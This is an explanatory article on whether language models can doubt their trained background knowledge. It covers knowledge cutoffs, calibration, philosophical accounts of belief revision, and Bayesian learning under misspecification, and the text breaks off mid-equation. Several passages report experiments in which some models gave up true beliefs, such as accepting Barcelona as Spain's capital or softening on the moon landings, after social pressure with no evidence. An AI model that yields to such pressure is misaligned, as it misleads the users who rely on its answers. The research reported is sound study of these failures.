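# Whether AI systems can entertain the possibility that their own background knowledge is wrong

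## What a language model learns, and what doubting it would mean

A large language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model learns about the world from an enormous body of writing that its developer collected up to some date. Some of that writing was wrong when it was written, and more of it goes out of date every month. Researchers in machine learning and philosophy ask whether a model can treat what it learned as possibly mistaken, and whether it revises its view of the world by the right amount when it receives new evidence. This matters because people ask models about current events and use them to work on open scientific problems, and in both cases an assumption that looked safe in the training text can turn out to be false.

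### Training, weights and context

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

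That penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Suppose a phrase occurs a hundred times in the text and continues one way 95 times and another way 5 times. The model does best by giving the two continuations probabilities of 95% and 5%, whichever is correct. It learns the training distribution, the pattern of what people tend to write.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that any real collection of text contains errors and half-truths, and prove that a model would still make errors if its training text were perfectly truthful. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has barely seen one cannot work it out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining (a "base model") should make up at least about 20% of birthdays. A model's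 background knowledge, meaning what its weights store from training, therefore includes mistakes of its own as well as those it learned from people.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. The Olmo models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter rounds on selected text. Post-training then finetunes the model on sample answers, trains it to prefer the better of two answers, and rewards it for answers that a program can check. For the larger model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. Most of what the model has read about the world therefore comes from the earlier stages, but post-training strongly affects how the model uses it. *Represented but misread*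 (2026) compares six open base models with their post-trained versions and traces the effect of post-training to how the models read out what they represent.

When training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. Newer information has to reach the model through its context, the text it receives while in use, such as instructions, documents, search results and the conversation so far. Contexts can be long. A model that Anthropic released on 1 September 2026 accepts a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words, according to its documentation, *Claude Fable 5.1*. But a correction in the context doesn't change the weights, so the old belief returns in a new conversation unless someone supplies the correction again.

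A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text holds little or nothing. The cutoff is gradual, because people go on writing about an event for years and any collection of text therefore covers its own last months thinly. Anthropic lists a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For its small model Haiku 4.5, that date is February 2025, although the training data ran to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* *Dated Data* (2024) found that cutoffs also vary between sources within one model, partly because web archives hold material that does not match the archives' dates. A model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 could give a user tax advice based on the rules of 2022.

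A model's answer about its own cutoff is also unreliable. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff was April 2024. Its developer gave January 2025, and the benchmark's test found a boundary at December 2024.

### What people write and what is true

Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026. On 20 July, six weeks before its release, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister (Los Angeles Times, *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade*, 2026). Pretraining teaches a model that, in the first half of 2026, people wrote that Starmer was prime minister. That will always be true, but "Starmer is prime minister" stopped being true on 20 July. The central question is whether the model treats "Starmer is prime minister" as a separate claim that could be false.

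A language model can, in principle, entertain the possibility that its background knowledge is wrong. Its training text includes quarrels, retractions, novels and old almanacs, and it predicts all of these better if it keeps track of who is writing and when. A model that can continue both a flat-earth pamphlet and a geography textbook already distinguishes, to some degree, between what a certain kind of person writes and what is true.

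When every writer agrees on p, however, "p is true" and "everyone writes p" predict the same text, so pretraining does not train the model to distinguish them. The model should learn the distinction most easily on matters that people already dispute and least easily on mistakes that everyone shares, which are the ones it would be most valuable for a model to doubt.

Errors, like the passage of time, can make one of the two claims false while the other is true. If a wrong date of birth spreads from one encyclopaedia to a hundred websites, all 101 texts agree on the wrong date.

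A record in mathematics is a cleaner example. In October 2024 the volunteer computing project GIMPS (2024) announced the largest known prime number, 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. The previous record, 2^82,589,933 − 1, had stood since December 2018. A model with a cutoff in September 2024 had learned from nearly six years of text that the older number was the largest known prime, and it had also learned that the number is prime. A model that doubted by the right amount would doubt the record much more than the primality, because a larger prime could be found on any day but the older number will always be prime. The 2024 record still stands in December 2026, so a model that learned it in 2025 and repeats it today is right, but its answer is no evidence that it considered whether the record had been broken.

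Philosophers and scientists often speak of a framework, a set of assumptions that someone uses to interpret evidence. Suppose a user pastes in a news story about Prime Minister Burnham. The story looks like a hoax or fiction if the model assumes its training text describes the present, but it looks like ordinary news if the model assumes the text describes the world as of June 2026. The model can consider both readings if it can represent its framework as possibly wrong; otherwise it has only the first. Some deployed chatbots have denied the current date in this way.

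Such an assumption is hard to question because so much depends on it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) distinguish certainty (how strongly someone holds a claim) from centrality (how much else would have to change if the claim were false). A model may never state that its information is current, but every answer it gives from memory about a present office-holder, price or record relies on that assumption.

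### Supposing, doubting and revising

A model can doubt its beliefs only if it has some, and people disagree about whether it does. In the functional sense, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it and acts on it, whether or not the model is conscious. Sokol and colleagues adopt nearly the same test, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of philosophical accounts of belief allow systems built on language models to have beliefs, though accounts that tie belief to the details of human psychology may not. Whether it is useful to describe models as having beliefs is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 different questions about each of 500 cases from three fields, which were screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments.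 They then checked whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, predicted answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models, so the description fits some models better than others.

Three abilities are easy to run together under the heading of "being open to error".

*Supposing* that a belief is false means reasoning as if it were, without having to believe that it is. A model asked what would follow if Starmer had left office in July 2026 does this by working out the consequences without slipping back to the old premise partway through. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote standing instructions meant to convince a model of various false claims. The model used the claims in practical tasks and calculations but often gave them up when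 a second model argued against them, so it had reasoned from the claims without coming to believe them.

*Doubting* a belief means giving real probability to its being false. A reasoner's credence in a claim is the probability it gives that claim, and it shows in the numbers the reasoner states, the bets it makes, and whether it checks. In the prime minister's case, we can roughly calculate how much doubt is reasonable. Burnham was the seventh prime minister since 2016, so Britain had seen five handovers in the ten years before him, or one every two years. At that rate, the chance of at least one handover in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 had all the information needed for this calculation. Starmer also announced that June that he would resign, which should have pushed the figure far higher for any model trained on that news. On the base rate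 alone, a model answering from memory a year after its cutoff should name Starmer with a confidence nearer 60% than 99%, though it would do better to look the answer up.

Disclaimers are weak evidence of doubt. Sokol and colleagues count a model as suspending judgment only if it declines to endorse both the claim and its negation, so a model that mentions uncertainty but still affirms the claim does not qualify. This is a demanding standard, since someone with a credence of 70% may reasonably still give an answer. But the distinction between mentioning uncertainty and acting on it also applies to doubt about background knowledge. If a model warns that its information may be old and then drafts a letter to Prime Minister Starmer, the warning is its only sign of doubt.

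*Revising* a belief means ceasing to rely on it. A direct question is a poor test of this, because a model can repeat a correction it has just read. A better test is a task that would reveal the old belief without asking about it, such as the letter. Slocum and colleagues test for reliance on a claim indirectly, with practical tasks, questions about the claim's consequences, and rough estimates of quantities that depend on it.

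A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Slocum and colleagues further trained a model on documents that described gravity as an inverse-cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text that stated it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model find its way through a small maze drawn in text. In three failures they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose to move that way. Models can also revise a belief without good reason to doubt it. In experiments by Sokol and colleagues, some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after a user appealed to friendship and trust but gave no evidence.

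### Calibration

Calibration is the usual measure of whether a model has the right amount of doubt. It compares the model's stated confidence with how often its claims turn out true. Of 100 claims that a well-calibrated model holds at 80% confidence, about 80 should be true. But a model can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of its claims are more likely to be true. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

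Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, though no one designs it to. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this on questions like those in the training data, but no reason to expect calibration to survive reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and that post-training damages their calibration even when it makes their answers more accurate. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right still gains by guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

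Good calibration on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones, because calibration is an average. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of 1,000 claims. Of these, 950 concern settled matters, and 82% of them are true. The other 50 concern things that have changed since the training cutoff, and only 40% of them are true. In total, 799 of the claims are true, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. But on questions about recent changes, its confidence is double what it should be. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes miscalibration as particularly severe on rare questions and on inputs unlike the training data.

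Shared errors are worse because a calibration test can miss them. If the examiners take their answer key from the same textbooks as the training text, they will mark the textbooks' mistakes as correct. A model that repeats one of these mistakes with 99% confidence then gets a better calibration score.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can study different abilities with different methods. Philosophers can work out whether a reasoner could coherently question the assumptions it reasons with, but not whether any actual model does. Probability theorists can calculate the right amount of doubt under stated assumptions, and what happens to a learner when all its hypotheses are false, although a trained network may not behave like the ideal learner. Experimenters who contradict a model in its prompt can watch it entertain the contrary claim and sometimes revise its answer, but they have trouble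 telling whether it was persuaded or just did as it was told. Those who train false claims into a model know exactly which belief is wrong and where it came from, but that belief is artificial and may not be stored in the weights the way an ordinary one is.

Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal information missing from its answers, although the maze experiment suggests that such information may have little effect on what the model does. Transcripts from deployed chatbots record real failures, but usually without a controlled comparison or a reliable count of how often they happen. A model trained only on text from before some date can be tested on real rather than invented changes in the world, provided that no later text leaked into its training. When an AI system refutes something that experts assumed, it may have doubted the assumption, or it may have searched where nobody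 else had looked.

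## Philosophical arguments about questioning one's own foundations

Anyone who checks a basic assumption has to rely on other assumptions. Someone unsure whether their memory is reliable might compare it with an old diary, but then they have to trust that they wrote it honestly. The problem is sharper for a language model, because it can test what its weights store only against its context, which it interprets with those same weights. Several twentieth-century philosophers asked how anyone can revise basic assumptions under such conditions.

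### Repairs from the inside

Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, thought that science had no neutral starting point. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can never take it apart in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it.

Neurath was arguing against his colleague Rudolf Carnap, who held that some observation reports ("protocol sentences") need no checking. Neurath imagined a scholar called Kalon who writes two reports at once, one with each hand. In one, Kalon records seeing only a table in the room, and in the other, only a bird. Scientists cannot accept both, so they may have to reject even an observation report. Neurath compared the test to a sorting machine. Scientists feed in a new report, and a bell rings if it contradicts the laws and reports already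 inside. If the bell rings, they have to replace the report or rebuild the machine.

On Neurath's account, a scientist may doubt any sentence from the standpoint of the other sentences they accept, but must then make whatever further changes are needed to restore consistency. He gave no special standing to a person's own reports. People cling to their own reports more than to other people's, but he called this a historical accident, and he pointed out that someone who has lost their memory reads their own old notes as if a stranger had written them. A language model is in much the same position with its background knowledge, which it cannot remember acquiring. If a news report contradicts a stored belief, the model should not keep the belief just because it came first.

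A contradiction shows that at least one sentence is wrong, but not which one. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, objected in 1934 that if consistency were the only test of truth, a sufficiently consistent fairy tale would count as true. This is a problem for an AI system trained on both novels and newspapers, because consistency alone would not tell it which sentences are fiction.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) described a person's beliefs as a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. An unexpected experience shows that something in the fabric is wrong, but there are always several ways to repair it. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, then walks down it and finds none, will normally give up that belief. They could keep it by deciding that they were hallucinating, or even by changing the laws of logic,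 but hardly anyone would, because people prefer simple repairs that disturb their other beliefs as little as possible.

Quine concluded that people can hold on to any statement if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, and that no statement is safe from revision. He noted that some had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics. A belief is harder to give up when a person would have to change many others with it, which is why people rarely give up physics or logic.

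This conservatism has a mixed record. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they supposed that there was another unknown planet near the sun, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and astronomers needed Einstein's theory of gravity to explain Mercury's orbit. They could not have told in advance from the two anomalies alone which one required a new theory rather than a new planet.

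A model that reads one news story about Prime Minister Burnham is in a similar position. If it assumes that its training text describes the present, it can dismiss the story as a hoax with little change to its other beliefs. To dismiss twenty stories from different newspapers, it would have to posit twenty hoaxes or a conspiracy, whereas supposing that some months have passed explains all of them. Quine's preference for small and simple changes then favours giving up the more central belief that the training text describes the present.

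### The logic of giving up a belief

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson worked out a logic for such choices in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Logicians call it AGM, after their initials, and it is the nearest thing to a formal counterpart of Quine's picture. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. Writing Cn(X) for all the logical consequences of X, and ¬p for "not p", the theory has three operations:

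- Expansion adds a sentence p and its consequences, whether or not the result is consistent: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes enough from K that p no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- Revision adds p and keeps the beliefs consistent. The reasoner first makes room by removing ¬p and then adds p: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Contraction is the difficult operation, because there is usually more than one way to stop a sentence from following from the remaining beliefs. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson showed how a reasoner can choose by ranking beliefs by "entrenchment" and giving up the less entrenched ones first. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, since the reasoner cannot give up q and keep p.

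Suppose a model holds three beliefs in late July 2026:

- C: My training text describes the present.
- L: If my training text describes the present, Keir Starmer is prime minister.
- R: If a user pastes in a news story about Starmer's replacement, Starmer is no longer prime minister.

A user now pastes in such a story. Call this new fact N. C and L imply that Starmer is prime minister, and together with R they imply that no user will paste in such a story, so the model's beliefs already include ¬N. To accept N, the model must drop at least one of C, L and R, and dropping any one is enough.

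| Least entrenched belief | What the model believes after accepting N |
|---|---|
| C | Starmer has left office, and the training text is out of date |
| L | Starmer has left office, and the training text is current but wrong about him |
| R | Starmer is still in office, and the story is false |

The rows share the same evidence and logic and differ only in the ranking, which AGM takes as given. In a language model, the ranking would have to come from training.

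AGM also has three limitations that matter here. It treats beliefs as all-or-nothing, so it can represent revising a belief but not doubting it by 30%. It treats logic as fixed, whereas Quine would allow even logic to change. And revision always accepts the new sentence, so a model that applied it to every claim a user made would agree that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, as some models did in the experiments by Sokol and colleagues. Logicians have since developed versions that can reject new information.

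### Assumptions that evidence does not simply refute

Carnap thought that some basic commitments are not beliefs. In *Empiricism, semantics, and ontology* (Carnap, 1983; first published in 1950), he called a system of ways of speaking, together with the rules for using them, a "linguistic framework". He called questions asked within a framework internal questions. Within the framework of everyday things, people can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk and answer by looking. Within the framework of numbers, they can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred and answer by calculating.

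An external question is about a framework as a whole, such as whether the world of things is real. Carnap argued that being real in the scientific sense means having a place in a framework, so the word "real" has no clear meaning when applied to the framework itself. The sensible question is the practical one of whether to use the framework, which depends on how efficient, fruitful and simple it is. People can therefore doubt any claim within a framework by following its rules. They can also abandon the framework, and would then have to learn to speak differently, but this doesn't mean they have discovered that it was false.

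Quine thought the difference was only one of degree, and that choosing between scientific hypotheses is a practical matter too. Many philosophers found his criticisms decisive, but Bird (2003) argues in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that they leave Carnap's central points untouched. Philosophers also disagree about what a framework is. Broughton (2021) discusses in *Carnapian frameworks* a reading by Matti Eklund that takes a framework to be a natural language such as English.

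*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Henri Poincaré and Einstein interpreted the same formula differently. In special relativity, a moving observer's time is t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²), where t and x are the time and place of an event for an observer at rest, v is the speed of the moving observer and c is the speed of light. Poincaré had called t′ "fictitious time", but Einstein took it to be simply time. Carnap could describe Einstein's step as the choice of a better language for physics, while for Quine it would be the revision of a very central belief. On either account, a person or a language model could know the formula by heart and never take that step.

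The assumption that training text describes the present affects how a model reads almost everything, but by Carnap's standards it is an ordinary factual claim that can be refuted by checking the date.

The philosopher G. E. Moore claimed to know for certain that he had hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1969) agreed that such things are certain but thought "I know" was the wrong way to put it, since any proof would have to start from something no more certain than the conclusion. He asked instead whether it makes sense to doubt them. He remarked that people have no grounds for doubting that they have brains, yet one can imagine a surgeon opening someone's skull and finding it empty.

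Wittgenstein compared these certainties to the hinges of a door. Coliva explains in *Wittgenstein and Social Epistemology* that hinges look like ordinary factual claims, but people exempt them from doubt and investigation, which allows them to investigate other things. Historians who study what happened in 1926 do not investigate whether the earth existed then, because a doubt about that would also discredit every document they could use to settle it. In *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, Wright (2004) quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein imagines someone suggesting that our parents and grandparents might all be wrong about such a thing. People would answer "Nonsense!", and Wittgenstein wonders whether that is an argument or just a refusal to consider the idea.

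On this view, a person can doubt almost anything by relying on hinges, but whoever doubts a hinge loses the means of settling the doubt. Hinges can still change over time. Wittgenstein compared them to a river-bed, which channels the water but slowly shifts. One of his examples changed within two decades. In notes he wrote by 1951, he treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the moon, and the first moon landing took place in 1969. People gave up that certainty easily because they still trusted their televisions, newspapers and most of their physics. A model with a knowledge cutoff of 1951 would have learned the same certainty from its training text and would have needed the same sort of support to give it up.

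Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein meant any of this as a theory of knowledge. *Wittgenstein on Hinges* argues that he was not a hinge epistemologist.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described how whole communities change their assumptions. On his account, scientists work within a "paradigm", a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions. In normal times, a failed prediction counts against the scientist who made it. Scientists begin to doubt the paradigm only when serious anomalies accumulate, and they do not abandon it until they have a replacement. They have no neutral standpoint from which to compare the two, because each paradigm brings its own standards for a good explanation. They can also lose explanations when they switch. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a supposed ingredient of everything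 that burns, could explain why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contained it. Their successors had no explanation for the resemblance for some time.

If Kuhn was right, evidence against an assumption may do little to change minds until someone has a rival to it. For a model, the rival might be a minority view in its training text or a theory that nobody has written down. To doubt the assumption in the second case, the model would have to give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories it knows is true.

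### Arguments that training on text is not enough

None of these philosophers was writing about machines. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models handle knowledge very differently from humans. Others have argued more specifically that a system trained on text can only pass on the assumptions in that text.

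*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), by the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, compares language models to writing, print and libraries, which help people pass on what others have already found out. It distinguishes this from discovering something new, which a child or a scientist does by acting on the world and seeing what happens. In one experiment, children, adults and language models had to choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot works. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did worse.

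People pass on their ways of finding mistakes as well as the mistakes themselves. The training text includes retractions, failed replications and histories of abandoned theories that explain why they were abandoned. A model can learn from it that mathematical records tend to be broken and that small medical trials often mislead, and it can apply these lessons to a claim that nobody has corrected yet. But the text records only the errors that people have found, usually in hindsight, so it is a better guide to the kinds of claim that fail than to which current claim will fail next.

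Models also learn from more than text. Post-training rewards answers that pass automated checks, and code that crashes fails those checks no matter how many programmers have recommended it. A model that can run code or direct a laboratory experiment gets results from the world in the way Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik have in mind, so their argument is strongest against a model that only processes text.

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, focus on beliefs that go beyond the available evidence. They imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything written by then. Nearly all of that text puts the earth at the centre of the universe. They argue that the model would dismiss Galileo's view as delusional, because it can judge truth only by how often people assert a claim. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the eminent astronomer Tycho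 Brahe.

This argument gives too much weight to frequency. The 1633 model would have learned to continue both Copernicus and Ptolemy, just as a modern model can continue both a flat-earth pamphlet and a geography textbook, and it might well have been able to work out what each theory implied. It could then suppose that the earth moves, whatever it said when asked for its own opinion. Researchers can now test such predictions with models trained on historical texts.

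People also come out of the comparison less well than it first seems. Galileo's judges had inherited much the same books as the 1633 model and reached much the same verdict, as Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* points out. Galileo differed from them partly because his telescope had shown him moons circling Jupiter and phases of Venus that Ptolemy's system could not produce. This evidence was not conclusive, because Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, predicted the same phases. If the earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and astronomers did not measure such a shift until 1838. A well-calibrated reasoner in 1633 would have taken Galileo's view seriously without being sure of it. The 1633 model would be at fault if it gave that view almost no probability, but not merely for failing to side with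 Galileo.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that human flight was impossible. The physicist Lord Kelvin also declared heavier-than-air machines impossible. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December. Felin and Holweg conclude that nobody who matched their beliefs to the evidence should have believed in powered flight, and that new knowledge depends on people who hold such beliefs anyway, which they think language models cannot do.

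But the Wrights did not need to be sure that they would succeed. Suppose they had given themselves a 5% chance and valued success at a hundred times the money and effort of trying. The attempt would then have been worth five times what they put into it, and they would not have had to believe anything more strongly than the evidence allowed. The evidence was also better than the experts thought. Otto Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the crash that killed him in 1896, and the Wrights studied his data. LeConte based his limit on animals that fly by muscle power, so it was poor evidence about aircraft with engines.

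Felin and Holweg admit that they picked an example in which the unlikely belief came true. Plenty of inventors have believed just as firmly in perpetual motion. Felin and Holweg's answer is that a good theory directs people to experiments that can confirm it, and this is the most persuasive part of their argument. LeConte had plenty of data but misjudged which of it mattered, while the Wrights divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering and looked for the data they lacked. A model without tools cannot collect that data, but it can still doubt LeConte's conclusion and propose the experiment. Felin and Holweg also limit their claims to AI as it was in 2024, and allow that later systems might reproduce the reasoning they describe.

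Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers an especially hard case, Einstein's discovery of general relativity between 1907 and 1915. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws out what follows from given premises, induction finds general rules in many observations, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but cannot do the kind of abduction that produces new axioms.

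Einstein had very few errors to learn from. Newton's theory treats the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on as equal, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to a supposed planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost nothing to reduce. Einstein also could not have deduced his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. He found the most important one by imagining what a falling person would feel. Someone who falls off a roof feels no gravity during the fall, and a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see objects drop to the floor just as they do on earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy thinks that an AI system would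 need to act in a simulated physical world before it could take such a step.

The point about errors is weaker than it looks, because a learner that judged errors against the precision of the data would have noticed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, as astronomers did. The discrepancy was only about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, but that was far more than astronomers could attribute to imprecise measurement. Zahavy adds that a system looking for the simplest description might have kept Newton's theory and added an extra planet, but astronomers also proposed an extra planet.

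Zahavy also concedes that an AI system searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly have found the conflict that prompted Einstein's work, between a constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time, and that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have derived the rest of the theory. A system that finds the conflict already has a reason to doubt Newton. So the argument, if it succeeds, shows that a language model could not have invented Einstein's replacement for Newton's theory, a much harder task than doubting Newton.

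Einstein probably did not need bodily experience even to invent his thought experiment about a box floating in space, since he had never been in one. He reasoned from the textbook fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which Newton's theory accommodates but does not explain. A model trained on those textbooks would have the same fact available. Whether it would recognize the fact's significance is an open question, and only tests on a model not trained on Einstein's work could help answer it.

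People inherit part of their picture of the world too, although all these arguments contrast a machine that inherits its picture with people who supposedly work theirs out. Carnap remarked that everyone accepts the language of things early in life as a matter of course, and Quine described each person as having a scientific heritage plus "a continuing barrage of sensory stimulation". A deployed model differs from a person in that it gets such stimulation only through its context. It can revise a belief during one conversation, as the crew of Neurath's ship can replace a plank, but it starts the next conversation with the old belief.

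### Certainty as a condition of doubt

The hinge view also implies that doubt can go too far. Wittgenstein thought that a doubt about everything would not be a doubt at all. To learn from a news story that Starmer has left office, a model has to rely on the ordinary meanings of the words, and to assume that time passes and that newspapers usually report changes of government correctly. If it doubted these things as much as it doubted that Starmer was prime minister, the story would give it no reason to change its mind, leaving it no better off than a model that doubted nothing.

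Suppose, in the AGM theory of belief revision, that a reasoner ranks all its beliefs equally, apart from the truths of logic, and then accepts a sentence N about British politics that contradicts them. Its belief set K contains ¬N, so it also contains "either ¬N, or Paris is not in France", which follows from ¬N. If K also contains the unrelated belief "Paris is in France", that belief and the "either/or" sentence together imply ¬N, so the reasoner must give up at least one of them. Because it ranks them equally, it drops both. The same happens to every other belief that does not follow from N, so the result is K * N = Cn({N}), which contains only N and its consequences.

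Some of the models that Sokol and colleagues tested softened their position that the moon landings happened after a user argued that a language model has no real knowledge. If that argument were sound, it would apply equally to any claim, so it gives no reason to doubt the moon landings in particular. A news report with a date on it gives a model reason to doubt one particular belief, and leaves it certain enough about other things to check that belief.

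It is not obvious what would count as a hinge in a neural network. *Wittgenstein and ML* suggests looking at the network's design. A network might estimate from photographs of two children whether they are siblings. Being siblings works both ways, so the order of the photographs should not matter. One design compares the photographs using a table of adjustable numbers, and can learn from examples that the order is irrelevant. Another forces the table to be symmetrical, so that order cannot matter whatever the examples show. Both networks may end up ignoring the order, but further training could undo this only in the first. The essay compares the second network's built-in belief to a hinge.

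By that standard, a large language model has few hinges that a person would recognise. Its design fixes its vocabulary of tokens, among other things, but it learned that the earth is old, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Starmer is prime minister, and further training could in principle change any of these beliefs. If some of them work as hinges, it must be because of their role in the model's reasoning. Sokol and colleagues take this approach, and call a commitment "foundational" only if it helps to settle what counts as evidence for other claims. They include 2 + 2 = 4, because all counting and measuring presupposes it, but not that Madrid is the capital of Spain, because far less depends on it.

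A model that revised its beliefs well would need a sensible ranking of this kind, with arithmetic and the value of independent reports well above the name of any current office-holder. The assumption that the training text describes the present should be near the bottom, however many other beliefs depend on it, because it will eventually become false. The evidence on whether models have such a ranking is thin. Sokol and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and Thorne, who gave models contradictions and checked whether they preferred explanations that kept the more central facts. The models sometimes did, but often treated all the claims as equally open to revision.

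## What probability theory says about a learner whose assumptions are wrong

Probability theory can represent the degrees of doubt that AGM leaves out. It also lets us calculate exactly what happens to a reasoner when every theory it considers is false.

### Bayes' rule and credences of zero

The standard rule for changing credences takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

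P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The prior, P(H), is the credence in hypothesis H before seeing evidence E, and the posterior, P(H | E), is the credence afterwards. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of E if H is true. P(E) is the average of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. A reasoner can compare two hypotheses without P(E) by multiplying their prior odds by the ratio of their likelihoods.

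Bayes' rule updates a prior probability by multiplying it, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that reasoners should assign probabilities of zero and one only to logical falsehoods and logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 implored the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. A model that was 100% sure that Starmer was prime minister would stay sure after a million news stories about Prime Minister Burnham. If it instead gave Burnham a one-in-a-million chance, and each independent story were ten times as likely if he had taken office as if he hadn't, six stories would bring it to even odds.

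Cromwell's rule is easy to follow for hypotheses that a reasoner has thought of. But if the true hypothesis isn't on the reasoner's list, it has a prior of zero even though no one decided to rule it out. Statisticians call this misspecification. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) treats it as normal, and says social scientists generally agree that all their models are false. The paper also says that a purely Bayesian learner can come to know only what it already partly believed.

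### A coin whose true bias is missing

Suppose a learner assumes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time, and gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 50%. The coin is in fact fair, so the true hypothesis has a prior of zero.

Someone tosses the coin 100 times and gets 50 heads. The likelihood of that sequence is 0.6^50 × 0.4^50 if the bias is 0.6, and 0.3^50 × 0.7^50 if it is 0.3. The ratio is (0.24/0.21)^50, or about 793, so the learner is now 99.9% sure that the bias is 0.6. After 1,000 tosses and 500 heads, the odds are about 10^29 to 1. More evidence has made the learner surer of one hypothesis, even though both are false.

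The general result is due to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, a misspecified learner's credence ends up on the hypotheses that are closest to the truth in a particular sense, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q(x) is the true probability of an outcome x, and p(x) is the probability on some hypothesis, the divergence is

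D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)),

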